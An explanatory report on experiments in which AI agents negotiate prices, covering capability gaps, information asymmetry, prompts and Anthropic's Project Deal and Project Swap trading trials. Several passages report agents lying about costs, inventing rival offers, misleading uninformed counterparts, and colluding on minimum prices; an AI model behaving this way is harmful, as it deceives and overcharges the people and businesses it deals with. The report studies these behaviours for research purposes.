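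Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed a university announcement in December 2026 about an analysis that matches this one. It said the analysis tested five leading models, but the study dates from April 2026 and its models from 2025.

### GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini

The supply-chain study introduced earlier, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tests a capability gap more cleanly because both models come from the same company and generation. Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiate 480 wholesale contracts, with each model selling in half of them. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to produce and had a resale price of $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

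GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 of a round longer as a seller. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and mixing the models did not reduce the total gains, so the gap came almost entirely from how the two sides divided them.

Adding the runs in which each model faced itself gives the buyer's share for all four combinations.

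| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading a buyer's agent from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller, or $108 on a $4,000 surplus. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, the same upgrade gained 10.4 points, or $416. A shopper who pays for a better agent would presumably face the strong seller more often, since businesses can afford good models. But o3's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash was far larger against a strong seller, so the value of an upgrade depends on how bad the cheaper agent is.

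These were contracts between businesses, and neither side had an alternative deal. Each agent's prompt also included both sides' discount factors, which a real shopper and dealer would have to guess. In the mixed pairings, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the more patient side and about 26% when they were the less patient side. That difference was much larger than any that came from changing the model.

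The agents responded to patience, but less than the theory predicts. Across all nine models in the study, each playing against itself, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40% of the surplus, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 13%. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71% instead of 91%. If shops' agents behaved this way, the buyer whose car has broken down would lose less than Rubinstein's formula implies.

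The factors that Liang and Xu varied explained only 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares. They attribute 90% of that explained variation to patience and only 8% to capability. Both sides used the same model in the runs behind this comparison, so it provides little evidence about the effects of capability gaps.

They then tested whether a principal should tell an agent its true patience. Contrary to the theory, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers when the prompt understated their true discount factor of 0.9. Sellers did best on average with the true figure. A shopper could not easily do the same as these buyers, because the opposing agent in the simulations accepted the stated figure as fact.

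### Warm words and firm numbers

A firm and a consumer could use the same model but write different prompts for it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an open competition in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT tested the effect of prompts. Entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, and every agent then negotiated with the others in a series of scenarios, some of them simple sales and others contracts with several terms. Liang and Xu report a total of 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

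Negotiation research gives reasons to expect both forceful and friendly agents to do well. Dominant negotiators can signal resolve and set a favourable starting point, which may lead the other side to concede more. But models learn from human writing, so they may respond to friendliness as people do. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes in the competition. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

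This is a correlation among prompts the entrants chose themselves. A person who thinks to make an agent friendly may also give it better instructions about price, and the result can't separate the two effects. The roles were also invented. A retailer that always has another customer might lose little when its agent fails to close a sale, whereas a shopper trying to get a refund would lose a lot.

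The finding is compatible with Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results as a buyer. That model's weakness was conceding quickly, which a warm agent doesn't have to do. It can say, "Thanks, that's a lovely car, but I can't go above $21,000."

Liang and Xu also repeated their main experiment with agents that could exchange only numerical offers. The agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and most models' shares barely changed. Some changed more. When two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, for example, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% without words. This suggests that talk affects how some models bargain, but that much of the difference between models comes from the offers they make.

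### Fewer blunders, uneven splits

Among newer models, the gap between strong and weak has changed form more than it has shrunk. The strongest models now rarely make the worst mistakes. In Liang and Xu's self-play runs, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini, with a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 20.0%. They were the only two of the nine models that do not reason through a problem before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same weak group, had a rate of 2.9%. A free or built-in consumer agent that runs on an old or very small model could still make such mistakes.

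Agents still differ in how much of the surplus they win. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, although both avoided nearly all the blunders. Top models from different companies differed by similar amounts, and their ranking depended on the role. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller of the three flagships that Liang and Xu tested, keeping 27% of the surplus on average, but it did well as a buyer. With Gemini 3 Pro as the seller, Qwen3-Max got 61% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 got 43%, a difference worth about $730 on the used car. A shopper who chooses an agent by its general reputation could therefore pick the worse buyer.

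Knowing more about the other side does not automatically help a capable model either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over deals with several features. Agents told what the other side wanted used this information accurately in their private reasoning, but their results did not reliably improve. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. That fits o3's success with very high opening prices and suggests that a firm could gain from a crude tactic like opening high, even without the more capable agent.

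The best models are already strong negotiators against people. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases to compare models with students at an elite business school, and GPT-5 matched or beat the students. That helps a shopper whose agent bargains with a salesperson, as CarEdge's usually does, but the shopper loses this advantage once the dealer uses a similar model.

The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are from late 2025. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. Anthropic reran the trades dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This makes it less likely that a shopper could make up for a weaker model with a better prompt.

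Training might improve a small model's bargaining in ways that a prompt cannot. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on examples of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. After a second stage of training, in which they practised against GPT-4.1, they closed more deals again but lost some of the extra surplus. A supplier of consumer agents could use this method to make a cheap agent bargain better. A dealer chain could also train a model on records of its own negotiations, which could give it an advantage over shoppers whose agents run on larger models.

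## Simulations with unequal information and alternatives

Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that bargaining theory predicts a better-informed party can take most of the surplus, as when a dealer knows the most a buyer would pay. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a similar danger in expert services, where sellers know more than their customers and fraud is often impossible to prove.

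Simulated agents have often behaved differently. In several experiments, the better-informed agent got less, although the result depends on the rules of the negotiation.

### When one side knows both limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had agents trade ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and bananas. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. An informed agent saw the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed one saw only the range. Each of five models bargained against itself for up to six rounds, with 80 trials for each of four arrangements. As in the bread trial, both agents named a price in each round and traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask.

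The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

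The informed side got the smaller share with every model. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 sellers got 28% of the surplus and buyers got 69%, a seller advantage of −0.41. In the used-car example, the completed deals would correspond to a price of about $21,150 if only the dealer knew both limits and $22,580 if only the buyer did. Compared with trials in which neither side knew both limits, informing the seller raised the buyer's share by 15 to 18 percentage points in all five models, and informing the buyer lowered it by 6 to 21 points.

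Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the pull that an opening price has on later offers. The uninformed agent opens with an extreme price, and the informed agent concedes towards it. To see how this could work, suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, and each agent opens at the best price it thinks the other might accept. An informed seller opens at $2.55, because it knows the buyer can't go higher. An uninformed buyer opens at $1.20, the bottom of the seller's range. If they concede equally fast, they meet at about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75% of the surplus. If both or neither are informed, they meet at $2.10, an even split. Real agents don't bargain so mechanically, but both uninformed agents in the bread trial planned their opening prices around the other side's range.

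The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpfulness against their own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models under test, which is a reason to treat its scores with some caution.

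The uninformed side did better, which contradicts a passage in the paper that attributes the prices to this mixture of deception and trust and says the uninformed side conceded too much. The paper's conclusion gives a more plausible explanation, that the informed side's claims were not believable enough to move the price, while an extreme opening offer contained no claim that the other agent could doubt.

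An agent can even lose a sale by lying. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 whose cost was $22.40. When the buyer offered $25, the seller privately noted that this would be profitable but told the buyer it was below cost. The buyer raised its offer to $26, the seller repeated the claim, and the talks ended without a deal.

Bargaining over groceries is limited evidence of how agents would bargain over cars or refunds. Each model also bargained against itself, so the results don't show how a weak consumer agent would do against a dealer's strong, informed agent.

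### When one side knows the other's priorities

A dealer might also learn that a buyer cares most about quick delivery, and offer that in return for a higher price. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents make such trades. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour, and each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on both sides, with 100 trials per arrangement. A score of 0 means an agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

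| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors and the seller's loss is less than two, so the evidence is stronger that the information failed to help the seller than that it hurt the seller. The scores seem to leave out failed negotiations. If those count as zero, the buyer's score barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

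The agents understood each other's priorities fairly well. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right about over 70% of the priorities they attributed to sellers. But when an agent conceded something the other side wanted, it usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

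A real shopper would benefit only if the dealer allowed its agent to be this generous. But a firm could easily fix the price of each warranty and service package in advance, leaving its agent nothing to give away.

### Full disclosure and final offers

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, some of them much newer, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured the two sides' combined gains and how the sides divided them. In one setting, two agents held different stocks of two goods and negotiated a swap. In another, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

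Agents received either rankings or exact values. In the swaps, a ranking showed which good the other agent preferred. In the auctions, it showed the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. The table gives the total gains as a percentage of the maximum, for some of the models.

| Setting | Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
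| Swap | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swap | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Giving agents exact values reduced the total gains in the auctions for nine of the ten models. The auctions still paired the right buyers and sellers, who would have realized over 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded. But sellers set their asking prices further above their costs, and with nearly every model buyers bid further below their values, so many pairs failed to trade. The same could happen with the used car if each side could submit only one price. A dealer who knew the buyer could pay $24,000 might ask for $23,500, and a buyer who knew the dealer could accept $20,000 might bid $20,500. They would not reach a deal and would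 lose the $4,000 surplus.

In the swaps, knowing exact values led some models to make counter-offers that gained one side less than the other side lost. In the markets where GPT-6 Sol's second agent had more opportunity to make such counter-offers, that agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Other models used the values to find better swaps. When there were ten goods instead of two, and good swaps were harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. It is therefore doubtful that making everyone's limits public would remedy a dealer's information advantage in a simple sale, though it might help with a complicated contract.

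Erdogan and colleagues also found conditions in which the informed side gains, as theory predicts. In their third setting, a buyer and a seller haggled over one good. In the two-message version, one agent named a price and the other accepted or refused. When the seller named the price, its average gain was higher with all ten models if it alone knew both sides' price limits than if both sides knew only whether a worthwhile deal existed. When the buyer named the price, knowing both limits didn't help the seller with nine of the ten models. In auctions with four of the models, the sellers' share rose when only they were given exact values and fell when only the buyers were.

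The likely reason is that an uninformed agent can risk an extreme opening price only if it can change that price later. A buyer with six rounds can recover from a bid that is far too low, but a buyer with a single bid has to guess and loses the sale if the guess is too low.

The side that makes the only offer can take almost all of the surplus. When both sides knew both limits and had two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus if they named the price and 0.4% if the buyer did. On the used car, those shares mean prices of $23,892 and $20,016. With six messages, the sellers' shares were 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when the buyer did. Longer talks reduced the first mover's advantage much less with Grok 4.7, whose sellers still got 98.7% when they went first. Businesses usually set the rules of a sale, so a dealer could choose the two-message format.

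In all of these experiments, each agent knew what a deal was worth to its own side. A dealer's knowledge of the car is a separate advantage. A dealer who knows that the gearbox is failing gains by not mentioning it, even if the dealer's agent haggles badly over the price.

### Urgency and other offers

The two sides may also differ in how much they need the deal. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had agents negotiate over a house, with a limit of $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. In some versions one side was in a hurry and had poor alternatives, and in others it was "strong", with plenty of time and good alternatives. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides. The table gives the median prices when the prompt also described the house and its surroundings.

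| Model | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $230,000 | $233,800 | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $235,000 | $233,800 | $226,300 | $235,000 |

A strong buyer should pay less than a weak one, but this happened only with GPT-4.1-mini. Two of the models settled at the same price in all four cases. With o4-mini, the strong buyer paid the full $235,000, and a strong seller got less than a weak one. Removing the description of the house, which had nothing to do with leverage, cut the strong buyer's price to $225,000, the bottom of the range.

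Newer models do respond to need, so a buyer whose car has broken down may get a worse deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against each other. Buyers got 80.6% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller and 46.1% when they were much less patient. On a $4,000 surplus, that difference is worth about $1,380.

Unlike the agents in that study, a dealer's agent would normally have to infer a buyer's urgency from the conversation, which may be harder. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) provides a way to test this by varying how urgently the other side needs a deal while keeping both limits the same, so any change in an agent's bargaining is a response to the urgency and not to a change in the surplus.

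A buyer's agent could also pretend to have another offer. In the basic version of the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. A business that often deals with such agents would have reason to ignore their claims about rival offers unless they can prove them.

### Sellers that stop competing

Even a real rival offer helps only if the sellers compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard version of this setup, which economists call a Bertrand pricing game, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price just covers the cost.

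Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Collusion like this would take away much of the benefit of easy search. In the alternating-offers model, a rival dealer asking $21,000 lowered the used car's price to $20,980. If all the dealers' agents refused to sell below $23,000, the buyer would pay at least $2,020 more, no matter how many quotes the buyer's agent collected.

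The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competitors with equal costs can also end up at the same price. The size of the markup over wholesale cost matters more, but Anthropic's account doesn't include it. Anthropic suggests that agents built on the same model tend to act alike, so sellers using different models might compete more. Haggling might also make collusion harder to sustain, because dealers can't easily see each other's private discounts. The experiment resembles online shops with public prices more closely than it resembles dealers who haggle.

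### Whether firms could correct the weakness

A business whose agent makes poor use of what it knows could train the agent to do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, and rewarded it according to its share of the surplus. Against an untrained buyer, one training method raised the average price by 35% of the surplus and another by 47%, which would be about $1,400 and $1,900 on the used car. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer would have been better off not buying. Both trained sellers also became less honest, by 0.44 and 0.72 points on the judge's scale.

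These prices lowered the sellers' deal rates by 13 and 28 percentage points, which reduced the increase in their average profit to 31% and 18% of the surplus. When the sellers did not know the buyer's limit, prices rose by similar amounts, between 33% and 49% of the surplus, but the sellers' average profit fell, apparently because they lost many more sales. So the training mainly taught the sellers to demand more, and knowing the buyer's limit made those demands profitable.

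Suppliers of consumer agents could use the same training. A trained buyer agent that was given the seller's lowest acceptable price cut the price by about 45% of the surplus. Shoppers rarely know that figure, and without it the agent cut the price by 12% to 21% of the surplus. These tests used a small model with its reasoning switched off and an opponent that did not adapt, so the results could be quite different for commercial agents.

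Instructions have had less effect. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of negotiations that failed from 13% to 20%. The seller's score rose from 0.440 to 0.463, a difference of only about one standard error. The requirement might work better if it applied only to the seller, but the experiment didn't test that.

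A firm might not need a better negotiator. Ordinary software could subtract a few dollars from the limit a buyer's agent has revealed and present the result as a final price. The two-message experiments suggest this would often work, and the sellers Zhu and colleagues tested already made offers close to a buyer's budget once they learned it.

Consumers therefore should not count on an informed opponent to bargain badly. An agent that reveals its user's limit may still do well against an untrained opponent that haggles for six rounds, but it could lose nearly the whole surplus if the opponent makes a single final offer. Keeping limits secret prevents some sales, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, but mostly those in which the two sides had little to gain. The experiments also suggest that a consumer agent that learns what the dealer paid for a car should still open well below that figure,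 because buyers who knew the seller's limit tended to concede too much.

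## Experiments in which agents traded people's own goods

In the simulations, the experimenters decided what each side wanted, so no user could end up with something they disliked. Anthropic has run two experiments that add people and their belongings. In *Project Deal*, employees' agents sold household things to one another for money, and in *Project Swap* they exchanged books. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, used an imaginary car, but participants wrote the agents' instructions themselves and earned more if the agents bargained well.

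### A week of selling to colleagues

For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let agents buy and sell for them. Each had a budget of $100. Anthropic later gave each person a gift card worth $100 plus what their sales brought in, minus what their purchases cost. Before the trading, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. The answers went into their agent's prompt.

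The market ran in Slack, the office's messaging system. Software called on the agents in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer on someone else's, or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set format for offers. Agents could not consult their users, and users could not step in. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

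Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed, or which run's deals would be carried out. After they had answered a survey about all four runs, Anthropic told them that the deals from one of the all-Opus runs were the real ones, and people met to hand over their goods.

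In that run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 because its user had told it to buy itself a present. Another bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The random assignment makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku unusually clean. If people had chosen their own agents, those who picked the better model might also have owned better things or set firmer prices. Many people also had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both. The wishes and belongings in the mixed runs were real, but nobody carried out the deals, so no employee lost money because of a weaker agent.

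### What the better model was worth

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
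| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The difference in the number of deals is large, since the average person took part in between five and six per run, counting both purchases and sales. The price effects come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, so they compare each item with itself. They are small in dollars partly because prices were low, with a mean of $20.05 and a median of $12. Sellers with Opus got more by about 13% of the mean price, and buyers with Opus paid less by about 12% of it. Together, the estimates imply that the same item cost about $5 more when the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku than in the reverse case.

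In the most striking example, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested agents bid the price up. The Haiku agent asked for $40, and a buyer negotiated it down. Much of the gap was already present in the opening prices, as it was with o3's high opening prices in the simulations.

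These examples show effects far larger than the average. Anthropic's account also reports a mean price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different goods. The $2.45 figure is a better estimate of how much a weaker agent costs its user.

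Even that figure may be too high as a measure of haggling. The agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case part of its advantage would come from search. The user benefits either way, but a consumer agent that can deal with only one company would lose that part of the advantage.

Like CarEdge's discounts, these dollar effects don't show how the surplus was split. In percentage terms, Haiku buyers did far worse than the weak buyers in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, who paid 1% to 2% more. The gap may exist because second-hand goods have no list price to limit what a seller can ask.

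Anthropic sells both models and has a commercial interest in the more powerful one getting better deals. But the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss for that reason, and Anthropic published its full estimates, including those that were not significant.

### Whether people noticed

The claim that drew the most attention was that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. It appears in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* and in Anthropic's own summary. The claim rests on three parts of the survey, none of which can establish it.

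Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. But an average on this scale can hide complaints. People with Haiku agents did worse as both buyers and sellers. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, their complaints about buying and selling would have largely cancelled out.

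In another part, people rated their satisfaction with each deal on a seven-point scale. Opus users' ratings were 0.22 points higher, which would fit with people preferring the better agent's deals, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.378).

The third part asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic used a sign test and found that a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time if people were equally likely to rank either model's run higher. The survey therefore provides no firm evidence that people could tell the difference.

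The result also provides no firm evidence that they couldn't. With 28 people, it is compatible with a true preference for Opus of about 40% to nearly 80%. It would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had chosen Opus. Even if 70% of all users would prefer the Opus run, a sample of this size would include 20 or more who chose it only about half the time. If the true split is about 61% to 39%, as Anthropic observed, an experiment would need around 170 people to have a good chance of detecting the preference.

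Having people rank whole bundles is also an indirect way to ask them about prices. The weaker agent's prices cost a typical person about $14 (roughly $2.50 on each of five or six deals), in addition to the deals it failed to make. Someone could see that loss and still prefer the Haiku run because it included a book they had wanted for years. Participants also had no particular reason to look for a difference, since they didn't know that there were two models.

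The survey made a weak agent easier to notice than it would be in a shop, though, because participants saw the results of all four runs. The bicycle's seller, for example, could compare $38 with $65. A shopper sees only one price and never learns what a better agent would have paid. Many consumers would quite likely fail to notice a weak agent, and this lack of comparison is the main reason to think so. Anthropic notes that it did not design the experiment to study this question in depth.

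### Five minutes about books

Better haggling would not have prevented the mistake with the duplicate snowboard. The agent had apparently worked out its user's taste very well, but it lacked information about what he already owned. *Project Swap*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much such gaps matter.

Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and their agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports 201 participants.

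The main improvement over *Project Deal* was a separate record of what people wanted. Each participant ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent produced from the chat. Anthropic could also use the participant's ranking to score how well the agent had done for them, without relying on their satisfaction. Because nobody had to fill in a new survey after every run, it was practical to replay each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

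The typical agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, since people's taste in books is hard to describe. But an agent choosing between two books for its user would still choose wrongly about four times in ten. These mistakes may matter less than their number suggests if most of them involve books that the person likes about equally.

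Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Suppose a reader would most enjoy a history of Rome but mentioned only a thriller in the chat. Their agent might trade the history for a detective novel, and the other agent would agree. Both agents would have negotiated competently with the information they had, and a stronger negotiator would only have been more likely to get the reader the wrong book.

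When a consumer deals with a company, this problem mainly affects the consumer. A bookshop's agent can get the price, cost and stock from the shop's records, but the customer's agent has to find out what the customer would enjoy. Shahidi and colleagues expected the same imbalance between home sellers and home buyers. A shopper who wants a specific phone model would lose much less from this problem than one who asks for a good birthday present.

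More questions would help, and so would letting the agent ask them later. One message to the user would have kept the agent from buying the second snowboard. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients. Colliander also reports that the *Project Swap* researchers suggest agents may need certification like the licensing exams human brokers take, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A result like the 61% could be the score on that test, though someone would have to set the passing score.

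### What instructions changed

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic compared the results of participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively with those of participants who didn't. Claude read each participant's interview and classified the instructions as aggressive or not. One participant wanted the agent to open with very low offers and negotiate hard, while another worried about what colleagues would think of a haggler.

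Aggressive instructions made no significant difference to whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The agents could follow instructions about style. A participant named Rowan asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, wiping away a tear as part of the act when it found a folding bicycle. When both agents ran on Opus, the seller asked for $75, the cowboy offered $55 because the bicycle needed repairs, and they agreed on $65. Both agents still seem to have haggled in the usual way.

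People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Controlling for the asking price also excludes any gain an aggressive user might get by asking for more. If a seller says "be tough, and ask for $60," the second instruction may be the one that raises the sale price. However, these sellers may also have asked for more because they owned better things.

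*Project Swap* dealt with the first of these problems, because Anthropic chose the instructions. By Colliander's account, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing an agent's model from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

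In the MIT competition, by contrast, colder agents tended to do worse. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an advantage of 0.02 is close to none, and neither result gives a shopper much reason to ask for a ruthless agent.

### The same car, different authors

Imas and colleagues found that people's instructions had much larger effects. Each participant wrote one strategy for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent in the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000, the same as in the used-car example. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents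 over several rounds. Each person received a bonus of one thousandth of the average surplus their two agents obtained, so someone whose agents got half the surplus in both roles earned $2.

In this design, everyone had the same goal of getting as much of the $4,000 as possible, whereas in *Project Deal* a person might accept a low price just to get rid of something. Any consistent difference between participants' results therefore came from how they instructed their agents. Results would still vary somewhat if everyone wrote the same instructions, because a language model doesn't respond identically every time.

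As Imas describes the experiment, outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated over the same car themselves. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results. Embeddings of people's instructions (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) explained 63%. Some of this fit may be due to chance because an embedding has so many numbers, but the instructions clearly mattered a great deal.

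The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, yet the writers' gender and personality still helped to predict the outcomes. *Agentic Interactions* reports that some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people. So an agent does not simply reproduce its user's strengths and weaknesses as a negotiator. For example, someone who gives way easily in person might write firm instructions. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

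Anthropic notes that its finding on aggressive instructions is somewhat in tension with this study. One likely reason is that Anthropic sorted users into aggressive and not aggressive, while the car sellers and buyers wrote whole strategies. These could include an opening price, a schedule of concessions and a point at which to walk away, so two equally polite strategies could produce very different prices.

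Another possible reason is the interview. In *Project Deal*, Claude asked everyone for prices and preferences, and Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt. Someone who would have written poor instructions could still answer these questions. If this explains part of the difference, the supplier of a consumer agent could protect its less fluent users by interviewing them instead of giving them an empty text box.

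Imas's slides report that better models made "not much of a difference", whereas in both of Anthropic's experiments the model mattered more than the instructions. These results are compatible if the slides mean that the differences between authors remained when all the agents used a better model. Upgrading everyone would give nobody a stronger agent than their opponent, but an Opus user facing a Haiku user did have a stronger agent.

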